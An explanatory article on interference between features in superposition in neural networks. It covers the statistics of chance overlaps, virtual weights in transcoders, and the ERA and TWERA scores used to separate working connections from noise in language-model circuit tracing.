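# Interference Between All Pairs of Features in Superposition: Telling Working Connections from Noise

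## Why nearly every pair of features is connected

Interference is the influence that one stored property of the input has on another because the two share dimensions in a neural network. It appears whenever a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, as large language models seem to do on a large scale. Networks work well despite it. It is mainly a problem for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by its parts and the connections between them, because it connects almost every pair of parts, whether or not the connection does anything.

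### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that the text is in French, the last word was a surname, or the code has just closed a bracket. Most work in the field assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of the network's internal activations. The activation vector for an input is then roughly the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists some representations that fit this assumption badly, such as days and months arranged in circles within a two-dimensional plane.

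A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps one activation vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because all the layers communicate through it and it does no processing itself. The channel is narrow compared with the number of neurons that use it. A single MLP layer (the part of each block that works on one token at a time) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, the neurons on either side of the midpoint of a 50-layer model outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

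### Storing more features than dimensions

In this section, *n* is the number of features, *m* is the number of dimensions they share, and *k* is the number active on one input. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, so if *n* is greater than *m*, some pairs of features must overlap. The overlap of two vectors of length one is their inner product, which is 0 at right angles, 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that some decoder must still be able to recover the feature values, since otherwise any set of overlapping vectors would count.

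*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce such an arrangement. The paper's small network compresses *n* feature values into *m* dimensions and is trained to recover them. If the output is a linear function, the network keeps the *m* most important features and drops the rest. When the output passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and each feature is rarely active, the network stores more than *m* features, with some overlap between them.

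The mechanism is easiest to see with three features in a plane. Give each a direction of length one, at 120 degrees to the other two, so that every overlap is −1/2. To read feature *i*, take the inner product of its direction *w*ᵢ with the activation vector. If the feature values are *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, the readout is

*f*ᵢ + the sum, over every other feature *j*, of (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) × *f*ⱼ

The first term is the signal. The sum is cross-talk, which the readout picks up from whatever else is active. The outcome depends on how many features are active together:

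| Feature values | Readouts before the ReLU | Readouts after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the cross-talk is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the recovery is exact at any strength. When two are active, each comes out at half its value. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

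On its own, the ReLU removes only negative cross-talk. A network can suppress small positive cross-talk with a negative bias, which subtracts a constant before the ReLU, but the bias also shrinks genuine signals.

Whether sharing a dimension reduces error depends on how often features are on together. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability *p* and off (0) otherwise. The ReLU readout fails only when both are on, which happens with probability *p*², and it then gets both wrong, so the expected squared error is 2*p*². Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as off would give an error of *p*. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half, and a much lower one when features are rare. At *p* = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with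 sharing and 0.01 without it. This advantage largely disappears without the ReLU, because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

These calculations treat features as independent, but properties of real text often occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a similar network to record which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together ended up with positive overlaps, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas" where the standard account predicts only noise. The effect was most prominent when dimensions were scarce or when training penalised large weights. An overlap in a trained network may therefore reflect a pattern in the data rather than an accident of crowding.

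### Estimating the features of a language model

Experimenters choose the features in a toy network but have to estimate them in a language model, usually by fitting a dictionary. A dictionary is a list of far more than *m* directions, a few of which at a time add up to the observed activation vector. A sparse autoencoder learns this list by reconstructing activations. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed transcoders for tracing connections. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active substitute for an MLP layer, trained to produce the same output as the layer from the same input.

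Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature activates, given the contents of the residual stream. The feature then adds its decoder vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) fitted cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer, to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest has a dictionary of 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token. The researchers chose the dictionary's size, so 30 million is not a count of the model's own features. A dictionary can also split one of the model's features into several entries.

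### From stored features to connections

A network has to store features and also compute some of them from others. Chris Olah, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), worked out how superposition affects the weights that do this computation, and called the result weight superposition.

Imagine a much larger network in which every feature has a dimension to itself. It would have an ideal table of weights from the features of one layer to those of the next, and the table might be mostly zeros. The real network has no room for that table and must fold it into a small matrix between two crowded spaces. Each ideal weight enters the matrix along the direction of its source feature and the direction of its target feature. Anyone who then reads the matrix between features *a* and *b* gets a contribution from every ideal weight at once:

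apparent weight from *a* to *b* = the sum, over all pairs *i* and *j*, of (ideal weight from *i* to *j*) × (overlap of *a* with *i*) × (overlap of *b* with *j*)

Suppose each of two layers has three features, represented by the three directions at 120 degrees, and the ideal circuit has only one connection, of strength 1, from the first feature in the lower layer to the first feature in the upper layer. All nine pairs of features across the layers still have a nonzero measured strength. It is 1 for the intended pair, −1/2 for each of the four pairs that share one feature with it, and 1/4 for each of the four that share no feature with it.

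In a transformer, a layer can connect to any later layer, not only the next one. Whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there for all later layers unless something cancels it. Elhage and colleagues could therefore define virtual weights between any two layers by multiplying the earlier layer's write matrix by the later layer's read matrix. The virtual weight between two features is a single number, the inner product of the source feature's write vector and the target feature's read vector.

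A table of these numbers for all pairs has *n* rows and *n* columns, but every entry is computed through the same *m* dimensions. An entry is zero only if the writing vector and the reading vector are at exactly a right angle. Small networks achieve this for some pairs. In the toy models of 2022, features often settled into small groups at right angles to each other. With millions of features and a few thousand dimensions, the same arrangement would put thousands of features in each plane, where neighbours would be almost indistinguishable. Many small overlaps do less harm than a few huge ones, because a ReLU with a negative bias can filter out small cross-talk, but spreading the overlap this way leaves hardly any pair at exactly zero.

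Even when the intended circuit is sparse, the table may be unable to match it. Suppose the circuit only copies each of *n* features to its counterpart in a later layer. Its table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. That table has rank *n*, meaning that none of its rows is a combination of the others. A table that passes through *m* < *n* dimensions has rank at most *m*, so it cannot be the copying table. Shi and colleagues show that, for any choice of writing and reading vectors, the squared errors over the whole table sum to at least *n* − *m*.

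In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reinterpret the 2022 toy network as a copying circuit of this kind. For three features in a plane, its table has three useful entries of 1 and six unwanted entries of −1/2. Unwanted entries like these are interference weights, which are virtual weights that exist because features share dimensions and that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

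The same thing happens in a network trained on text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wrote out all of the virtual weights, about 331 million, among the tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. On the direct path from the token "IN" to the model's output, the largest weight makes "utions" more likely as the next token, though this continuation never occurs in the training text. Ameisen and colleagues expect that in a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the millions of features that share the residual stream "will all be connected", including pairs that are never active together.

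### Overlap, virtual weight and effect

Overlap is the similarity between two features' stored directions in one space, while a virtual weight measures how strongly what one feature writes matches what another reads. A transcoder feature has separate vectors for writing and reading, so neither number determines the other. For example, the write vectors of a feature for opening quotation marks and a feature for reported speech could be at right angles, giving an overlap of zero, and the first feature could still have a large virtual weight to the second.

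Both numbers are fixed after training, but the effect of one feature on another depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one is the virtual weight multiplied by the earlier feature's activation, which changes from token to token. With a virtual weight of 0.5, a source feature at activation 4 adds 2 to the target's input, and at activation 0 it adds nothing. In the largest Haiku dictionary, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on an average token, so nearly all the connections in the table contribute nothing at any moment. Even a nonzero contribution may have no effect, because the target feature can stay below its threshold. The product also covers only the direct route through the residual stream. Attention adds other routes by moving information between tokens.

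Many researchers study how features affect one another on one input at a time. Olah and colleagues say their group did so mainly to avoid interference weights. But this method only shows what happened on that input. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it or whether Polish surnames always do. The weights, by contrast, are the same for every input, and they can be easy to interpret. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the tokens with the strongest direct connections were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the researchers could guess the feature's role without looking at any text.

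Size alone doesn't show which entries in the table are working connections. Olah and colleagues give the example of a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) whose meaningful and meaningless connections overlap in strength. They think it quite likely that interference weights can be ignored when checking a model's alignment, though they are not fully convinced. They also mention the hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a network err. Anyone who hopes to understand a whole network from its parts, as one reads a computer program, needs to know which of the table's hundreds of millions of entries matter and whether the rest can be ignored.

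## How large the overlaps are by chance alone

Interpreting the size of a connection requires knowing what size to expect from crowding alone. The simplest baseline is a random layout of *n* unit vectors, each equally likely to point in any direction in *m* dimensions. This baseline is easy to calculate and predicts the typical overlap in trained models fairly well, although no trained network matches it exactly.

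### The typical overlap

If we rotate the space so that the first of two random directions lies along an axis, their overlap is the second vector's coordinate on that axis. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average overlap is zero. The second vector has length one, so the squares of its *m* coordinates add up to 1. It is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/*m*. The standard deviation of the overlap (its typical distance from zero) is therefore 1/√*m*.

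*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the full distribution of the overlaps. The probability density at an overlap of ρ is proportional to (1 − ρ²) raised to the power (*m* − 3)/2, which is very close to a normal distribution when *m* is large. The overlaps are also pairwise independent, so knowing how much *a* overlaps with *b* doesn't help predict how much *a* overlaps with *c*.

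Virtual weights follow the same rule, except that the standard deviation is multiplied by the lengths of the two vectors. If a write vector of length 2 and a read vector of length 3 point in unrelated directions, the standard deviation of their inner product is 6/√*m*. In 4,096 dimensions that is 0.094, so a virtual weight of 0.1 between them could easily arise by chance. The same weight between two vectors of length 1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero.

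Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, checked the rule in trained language models. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final activation vector into scores for the next token. Across four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap roughly followed 1/*m*. This average can hide differences between features. In their toy networks, frequent features had smaller overlaps than rare ones.

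### A floor under the average

Even by spreading the directions carefully, training can hardly make the average overlap smaller than it would be by chance. The proof takes five steps.

1. Write all the overlaps in a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. Each feature has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to *n*.
2. The directions have only *m* coordinates, so the table has at most *m* nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its own special directions). The eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here is *n*.
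3. The table is symmetric, so the squares of all its entries have the same total as the squares of its eigenvalues.
4. When *m* numbers add up to *n*, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal. Each is then *n*/*m*, and the squares add up to *m* × (*n*/*m*)² = *n*²/*m*.
5. The diagonal accounts for *n* of this total. The overlaps between different features therefore have squares adding up to at least *n*²/*m* − *n* = *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*.

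The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet this bound exactly. With *n* = 3 and *m* = 2, the formula gives 1.5, and the squares of the six off-diagonal entries, each −1/2, also add up to 1.5.

Dividing by the *n*(*n* − 1) off-diagonal entries gives a floor for the mean squared overlap. The largest squared overlap cannot be below the mean, so at least one pair must have an overlap, ignoring its sign, of at least

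√( (*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)) )

This is the Welch bound, which Welch derived to help design communication signals that interfere with each other as little as possible. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) notes that Welch obtained it as a corollary of the inequality for the sum of squares, and that most recent work treats that inequality as the main result.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the floor also applies when features have separate vectors for writing and reading, provided that each readout picks up its own feature with strength 1. The condition matters because scaling down every readout shrinks the unwanted entries. For the three directions in a plane, reading at a tenth of full strength cuts the unwanted entries from 1/2 to 1/20 in size, but it also cuts the wanted ones from 1 to 1/10, so the ratio stays the same. The lower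 floor of *n* − *m* for a copying circuit, in the previous section, allows for this scaling and includes the lost signal in the error.

### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose *m* is 4,096, a common width for a mid-sized language model, and *n* is 1,000,000. The standard deviation of a random overlap is 1/64, or 0.0156. The Welch bound is also 0.0156 to three significant figures. The best possible arrangement would lower the total squared overlap by only 0.4% compared with random directions, so training can barely reduce the average squared overlap.

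The extremes are another matter. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and with so many draws even very unlikely overlaps turn up in large numbers. The normal curve gives these expected counts:

| Overlap beyond, in either direction | In standard deviations | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.047 | 3 | 1.35 billion |
| 0.063 | 4 | 32 million |
| 0.078 | 5 | 290,000 |
| 0.094 | 6 | 990 |
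| 0.109 | 7 | 1.3 |

The normal curve slightly overstates the far tail. The exact density gives about 277,000 pairs with overlaps beyond five standard deviations. Because the overlaps are pairwise independent, this count varies little between random layouts, with a standard deviation of about 530.

Cai and colleagues also derived the distribution of the largest overlap. For these values of *n* and *m*, the largest overlap is about 0.11, or seven standard deviations. A rougher formula, √(4 ln *n* / *m*), gives 0.116. The maximum grows slowly with the number of features, so a bigger dictionary mainly adds more outliers of about the same size. With 30 million features in the same space, the largest chance overlap would be only about 0.12, but some 260 million pairs would lie beyond five standard deviations.

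A deliberate design could remove the outliers. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda, 2008) discusses sets of directions in which every overlap is either 0 or exactly 1/√*m* in size. Such a set can hold at most *m*(*m* + 2)/2 directions, and there is a known way to reach this maximum when *m* is a power of four. Since 4,096 is a power of four, there is room for about 8.4 million directions with no overlap larger than 1/64 (about 0.0156). The set is made up of groups of 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and 244 of these groups hold almost exactly a million features. Each feature then has zero overlap with the others in its group and an overlap of 1/64 in size with every feature outside it. The largest overlap is a seventh of what chance produces, while the average is practically the same.

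At the other extreme, one could take a single group of 4,096 directions and use each about 244 times. Borobia and colleagues point out that stacked copies like these also sit exactly on the floor. Most pairs of features then have no overlap, but each feature has an overlap of 1 with about 243 others, and no decoder can distinguish features that share a direction. Being close to the floor therefore doesn't show that an arrangement is good or that it was learned.

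Their measurements support this. For each set of directions, they calculated the lowest mean squared cross-talk that any linear readout could achieve, as a multiple of the floor. Seven random sets scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. They then tested 40 matrices from published work, 24 sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 MLP output matrices. These scored between 1.0055 and 1.2018, each further from the floor than its random counterpart. They also tested dictionaries trained by the same recipe on a copy of the small language model SmolLM2-135M with random weights. Those scored between 1.0038 and 1.0065, lower than the dictionaries for the trained model at all ten layers. The excess over the floor therefore seems to reflect what the model learned rather than the fitting procedure, though this rests on a single pair of models.

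### Searching many pairs

An overlap of 0.078 between two features is good evidence against chance if someone chose the two features before measuring it, because unrelated directions overlap that much in only about one in 1.7 million pairs. The same overlap is very weak evidence if it came from a sorted list of all the pairs, because chance alone would produce about 290,000 like it.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Cai and colleagues describe it for correlations, which are the same quantity as overlaps once each variable's measurements are centred and scaled to length one. With 50 unrelated variables and 30 measurements of each, the largest correlation between two of them can be as high as 0.615, which a researcher who saw only that pair would probably take for a real relationship.

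The problem remains for someone who studies one feature at a time. Among 999,999 random directions, the closest to a given feature will typically have an overlap with it of about 0.078 in size, and the tenth closest about 0.069. Even a feature with no real partners has a top-ten list, and someone who reads enough of these lists will find some whose members seem to belong together.

One remedy is to raise the threshold to about 0.116, which leaves only a 5% risk that any of the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs exceeds it by chance. However, this also discards every real connection below 0.116. The alternative is to accept some false positives and estimate how many there are. For example, if chance predicts 290,000 pairs above 0.078 and a real dictionary has 2.9 million, about nine in ten of those pairs would need some explanation other than chance, though the calculation cannot identify which ones.

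### Overlaps that training arranges

These estimates assume that the feature directions don't depend on the data, but training sets them partly according to which features occur together.

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that were never active together tended to point in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the cross-talk. Features that were always active together tended to be at right angles, or side by side when there were too few dimensions for that. One larger example had 20 features in 10 dimensions. The features were in two sets of ten, and all the features in a set were active together. Directions within each set were almost at right angles, so the overlap was mainly between the sets. A table of the overlaps between all pairs of these features has more near-zero entries than chance predicts, and also more large ones.

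Opposite directions have an overlap of −1. In 4,096 dimensions that is 64 standard deviations from zero, so it would not occur by chance however many pairs were searched. But the network may have given two features opposite directions only because they are never active on the same input.

Positive overlaps can be useful, as with "December" and "Christmas". The simplest case is two features that always have the same value, *f*, in a network with one dimension and no ReLU. If each has a weight of 1/√2, the readout of the first feature is half its own value plus half the other's. The total is *f*, and half of it comes from interference. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, and they show that it works in general when the feature values vary in only *m* independent ways. Each readout then gets a fixed share of its value from its own feature and the rest from correlated ones.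 The squared weights of this solution add up to *m*, compared with roughly *n* for a network that gives every feature a direction of length one and filters out the cross-talk, so training that penalises large weights favours constructive interference.

Real text fits that condition only approximately, so a network also needs filtering. The word "Beatles" in their Wikipedia experiment shows both. When it was the only active word, the network could barely reconstruct it. The network did much better in real passages, because related words such as the band members' surnames raised the readout for "Beatles". This interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias prevented a false positive. Not every word benefited so directly from related words. In a version with 800 dimensions, a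 linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

Overlaps depend on the number of dimensions as well as on the data. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on 12 artificial features that were correlated in a cycle, as the months are. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions formed a ring that followed the cycle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 they were at right angles. The correlations in the data were the same throughout, so a lack of overlap doesn't prove that two features are unrelated. These networks were small autoencoders that used the same weights for encoding and decoding, and nobody has yet worked out when a full language model would form one arrangement rather than another.

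In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) name the two reasons features might share dimensions. Incidental interference occurs between features that rarely or never appear together, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra". The network reuses the same dimensions to save space, and an analyst would like to undo the sharing. Structural interference occurs between features whose relationship the network needs to represent. The days of the week may share a subspace because their order matters, and separating them would lose that order.

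Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The overlaps are −1/2 within the triangle, −1 between "heads" and "tails", and 0 between the two groups. They recover such groups from the eigenvalues and eigenspaces of a matrix built from the weights, so the order of the features does not affect the result. But three unrelated features that are rarely active together form the same triangle, with the same −1/2 overlaps. The geometry can show which features share a subspace, and explaining why they share it requires evidence about the data or the task.

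Co-occurrence is also not enough to tell whether an overlap is due to chance. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so no two cities were correlated. The network still arranged the cities as a map, with similar representations for neighbouring cities, because it needed their coordinates to do the task.

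### From a surprising overlap to a working connection

The 1/√*m* rule applies to directions spread evenly over all the dimensions, but trained features often cluster. Clustering makes the eigenvalues unequal, which raises the total squared overlap (step 4 of the proof). Suppose the million directions were random but lay within 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions. The standard deviation of the overlaps would double to 0.031, so an overlap of 0.078 would be only 2.5 standard deviations from zero. About six billion pairs would exceed it by chance, instead of 290,000. An analyst who calculated the standard deviation from all 4,096 dimensions would mistake nearly all of these pairs for discoveries.

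A better baseline therefore keeps the overall shape of the real dictionary. One option is to draw random vectors that favour the same dimensions to the same degree as the real ones. Another is to fit a dictionary to a randomly initialised copy of the model, as in the SmolLM2 comparison, which also controls for biases of the fitting method. With a suitable baseline and a correction for the number of pairs searched, one can show that an overlap is too large to result from crowding alone.

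That still doesn't show that the model uses the connection, because a connection's effect depends on the input. Shi and colleagues classify claims about features by the evidence they need. In their scheme, showing that a network uses a feature requires an intervention, such as removing the feature and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted, so measuring angles is not enough.

A cut-off based on chance can also discard connections that matter. In 4,096 dimensions, a virtual weight of 0.0156 between vectors of length one is typical of chance overlap. But if the source feature reaches an activation of 40, it adds 0.6 to the target's input, which may be enough to activate a target that other features have already brought close to its threshold. The cut-off would discard this connection along with hundreds of billions of others of similar size or smaller. Angles alone cannot identify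 it, because its importance depends on how often the two features are active together and how strongly.

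## Computing the connections in a language model and ranking them by joint activity

A positive connection affects a token only if its source and target are both active there, so knowing which features are active together should help separate working connections from noise. Ameisen and colleagues tried this in *Circuit Tracing*, mostly on 18L, a small 18-layer language model that Anthropic uses for research. Their largest dictionary for 18L has 10 million features, and an average of about 88 are active on each token.

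### The virtual weight between cross-layer features

An ordinary transcoder feature has one decoder vector. A cross-layer feature has a separate one for its own layer and for every later layer. Suppose the source feature belongs to layer 3 and the target to layer 6. The target reads the residual stream before the MLP of layer 6 has added its output, so only the source's decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 can reach it. The virtual weight is the inner product of their sum with the target's encoder vector:

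virtual weight = (*d*₃ + *d*₄ + *d*₅) · *e*

In general, the sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. With two dimensions, the three decoder vectors might be (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, −1), which add up to (2, 1). If the encoder vector is (0.5, −0.2), the virtual weight is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

The summed vector differs between target layers and can be much longer for a distant layer than for the next one. Virtual weights that arise by chance grow with the lengths of the vectors, so a weight that would be unusually large between neighbouring layers may be ordinary between distant ones.

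### Paths that the formula omits

Besides the direct path that the virtual weight measures, a source can influence a target through attention heads and through other features.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example that depends on attention. The prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Features active on the earlier "Sally" support features for saying "Sally" at the end, but attention carries that support between tokens, so no entry in the table of virtual weights measures it.

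One can calculate a virtual weight through an attention head by inserting the head's matrix between the decoder and encoder vectors. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for a head in GPT-2 small that helps to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. The first-layer features with the strongest connections through this head included features for two-digit numbers, as expected. Doing the same for a whole model is much harder, because information can pass through several heads in succession and each head's contribution depends on where it attends, which changes with the input. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs for single prompts include the paths through attention, but take the attention patterns as given. A later paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), presents a method for explaining the patterns themselves in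 terms of features.

Paths through other features are missing for a different reason. If *A* excites *B* and *B* excites *C*, the table contains both weights, but their product is not the effect of *A* on *C*, because *B* has no effect on *C* unless *B*'s total input exceeds its threshold. The formula also omits normalisation, which rescales the residual stream by an amount that varies with the input.

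Finally, the table describes the transcoder, which only approximates the model. Dunefsky and colleagues found a GPT-2 feature that activated at 20.0 on "He was caught" and only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When they replaced the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. Most of the distinction between the two uses of "caught" had disappeared, so the transcoders' weights could not have fully explained it.

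### Large weights between features that are never active together

One feature in 18L, which Ameisen and colleagues labelled "Say a game name", prepares the model to name a game. They listed its largest virtual weights, both positive and negative. Some made sense, including those connecting it to another "Say a game name" feature and to a feature for ultimate frisbee. Many of the others were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

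To see whether this was typical, they sampled 1,000 features, spread equally across the layers, from their graphs for addition prompts. They computed all the virtual weights into and out of these features, and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data. Most of the weights were small, and in many of the bins for the smallest weights, fewer than one in ten weights joined features that were ever active together. More surprisingly, a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, also joined features that were never active together.

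It is not surprising in itself that a pair is never active together. With 88 active features, each token has about 3,800 active pairs, which makes about 570 billion over 150 million tokens. The largest 18L dictionary has 50 trillion pairs, so even if no pair occurred twice, about 99% would never occur. The large positive weights are more informative, because if size reliably indicated a working connection, nearly all of the top one in a million would have been in use. A large positive weight between features that are never active together does not affect the loss, so training does nothing to remove it.

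Ameisen and colleagues call this evidence of interference suggestive rather than conclusive, because their sample may have missed the tokens on which a connection matters. If two features are never active together in 150 million independent tokens, one can be 95% confident only that they are active together less than about once in 50 million tokens. At that rate, they would still be active together 20,000 times in a trillion tokens. Successive tokens are far from independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

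Negative weights are even harder to interpret. A strong negative weight may be the reason two features are never active together, so Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised that many large negative weights looked unused. The result is also limited because all 1,000 features came from graphs for addition and may not be typical of the dictionary. Lack of use alone does not show that a weight exists because features share dimensions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* acknowledges that the earlier work had suggested this explanation "without further evidence".

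### Weighting connections by joint activity

Dunefsky and colleagues had already combined weights with activations in 2024. In nine case studies, they tried to work out what a GPT-2 feature responds to without seeing the text that activates it. They looked for the earlier features that contributed most to it on a particular token, then used the weights to find what those features respond to. In one case, the earlier features responded to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and the researchers correctly guessed that the feature detects semicolons in academic citations. By their own assessment, five of the nine guesses were right, two were mostly right and two were wrong.

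That procedure starts from single tokens. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Ameisen and colleagues say Dunefsky's group also computed, averages over many. ERA is the average of the source's direct contribution (its activation times the virtual weight) over a large sample of tokens, counting it as zero wherever the target is inactive. The virtual weight is fixed, so it can come out of the average:

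ERA = *V* × average of (*s* if *t* > 0, otherwise 0)

Here *V* is the virtual weight, and *s* and *t* are the activations of the source and the target.

ERA also doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a feature's activations. Doubling the activations and halving the feature's decoder vectors would halve all its outgoing virtual weights, but the transcoder's output and the ERA of those weights would stay the same.

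The second score, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), deals with weak activations. A feature that is only slightly active is often responding to something unrelated to its main meaning, and ERA counts those tokens as fully as any others. TWERA weights each token by the target's activation:

TWERA = *V* × average of (*s* × *t*) ÷ average of *t*

The part after *V* is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by how strongly it activates the target. TWERA therefore estimates how much the source contributes when the target is active. It also puts common and rare targets on the same scale, whereas ERA is small for every connection into a rarely active target.

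An invented example shows how the scores behave. Suppose a sample has 1,000 tokens, and a feature for naming a game has an activation of 4 on five of them, 1 on another five, and 0 on the rest. Five other features connect to it:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Activation where target is 4 | Activation where target is 1 | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tide tables | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
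| Board games | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.8 |
| Sports scores | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary prose | 0.02 | 20 | 20 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Film titles | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For board games, the average of *s* over tokens where the target is active is (5 × 5)/1,000 = 0.025, and multiplying by 0.2 gives an ERA of 0.005. For TWERA, the average of *s* × *t* is (5 × 5 × 4)/1,000 = 0.1 and the average of *t* is 0.025, so the score is 0.2 × 0.1/0.025 = 0.8.

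The tide-table feature has the largest positive weight but is never active with the target, so its score falls to zero, below that of a board-game feature with less than a quarter of its weight. ERA scores the board-game and sports-score features equally, while TWERA scores the board-game feature four times as high because it is active when the target is strongly active.

When Ameisen and colleagues re-ranked the connections of the "Say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of the top connections were interpretable. The other "Say a game name" feature and the one for ultimate frisbee stayed at the top of the list, while many unrelated features dropped off. They concluded that the virtual weights contain a useful signal once the interference is removed.

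The example is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Features that are active together tend to concern the same subject, so any ranking based partly on joint activity will put related-looking features near the top, whether or not the connections between them have any effect. A stricter test would compare the TWERA list with one based on joint activity alone, to see how much the virtual weights add. Another approach is to test the scores in a toy model where the right answer is known, as Olah and colleagues did.

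### Small weights with high scores

The ordinary-prose feature in the example has a virtual weight of only 0.02, which could easily arise by chance, but TWERA ranks it above the sports-scores feature because its activation is high. Ameisen and colleagues also found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA scores in 18L. TWERA therefore removes large unused weights and also changes which of the remaining connections look important.

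Some of these promotions are justified, because a strongly active source can matter despite a small weight. But if the ordinary-prose feature has an activation of 20 on nearly every token, it adds the same 0.4 to the target's input each time, so it acts like a constant bias and does little to determine when the target is active. TWERA measures how much input a source provides when the target is active, which is a poor guide to why the target responds to some tokens and not others.

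The scores also depend on the text sampled, and *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) criticises TWERA for this. In the invented example, suppose the tide-table feature had an activation of 3 on the five tokens where the target's activation is 4, perhaps because the sample included the rules of a sailing game. Its TWERA would rise from 0 to 2.16. Five tokens in 1,000 would move it from the bottom of the list to the top, although its virtual weight would still be 0.9.

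Any such ranking must depend partly on data, because whether a connection matters to a model's behaviour depends on the inputs the model receives. This makes it risky to delete connections because they score zero. A sample of ordinary web text may contain no examples of a rare language or an unusual kind of request, and a connection that matters only for those inputs would get the same score as one that never matters.

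### Why successful inhibition gets a score of zero

In the table, the connection from film titles to the game-naming feature has a weight of −0.9 and a score of zero. The connection might be noise, or it might stop the model from naming a game when the text calls for a film. We can't distinguish these possibilities using either score.

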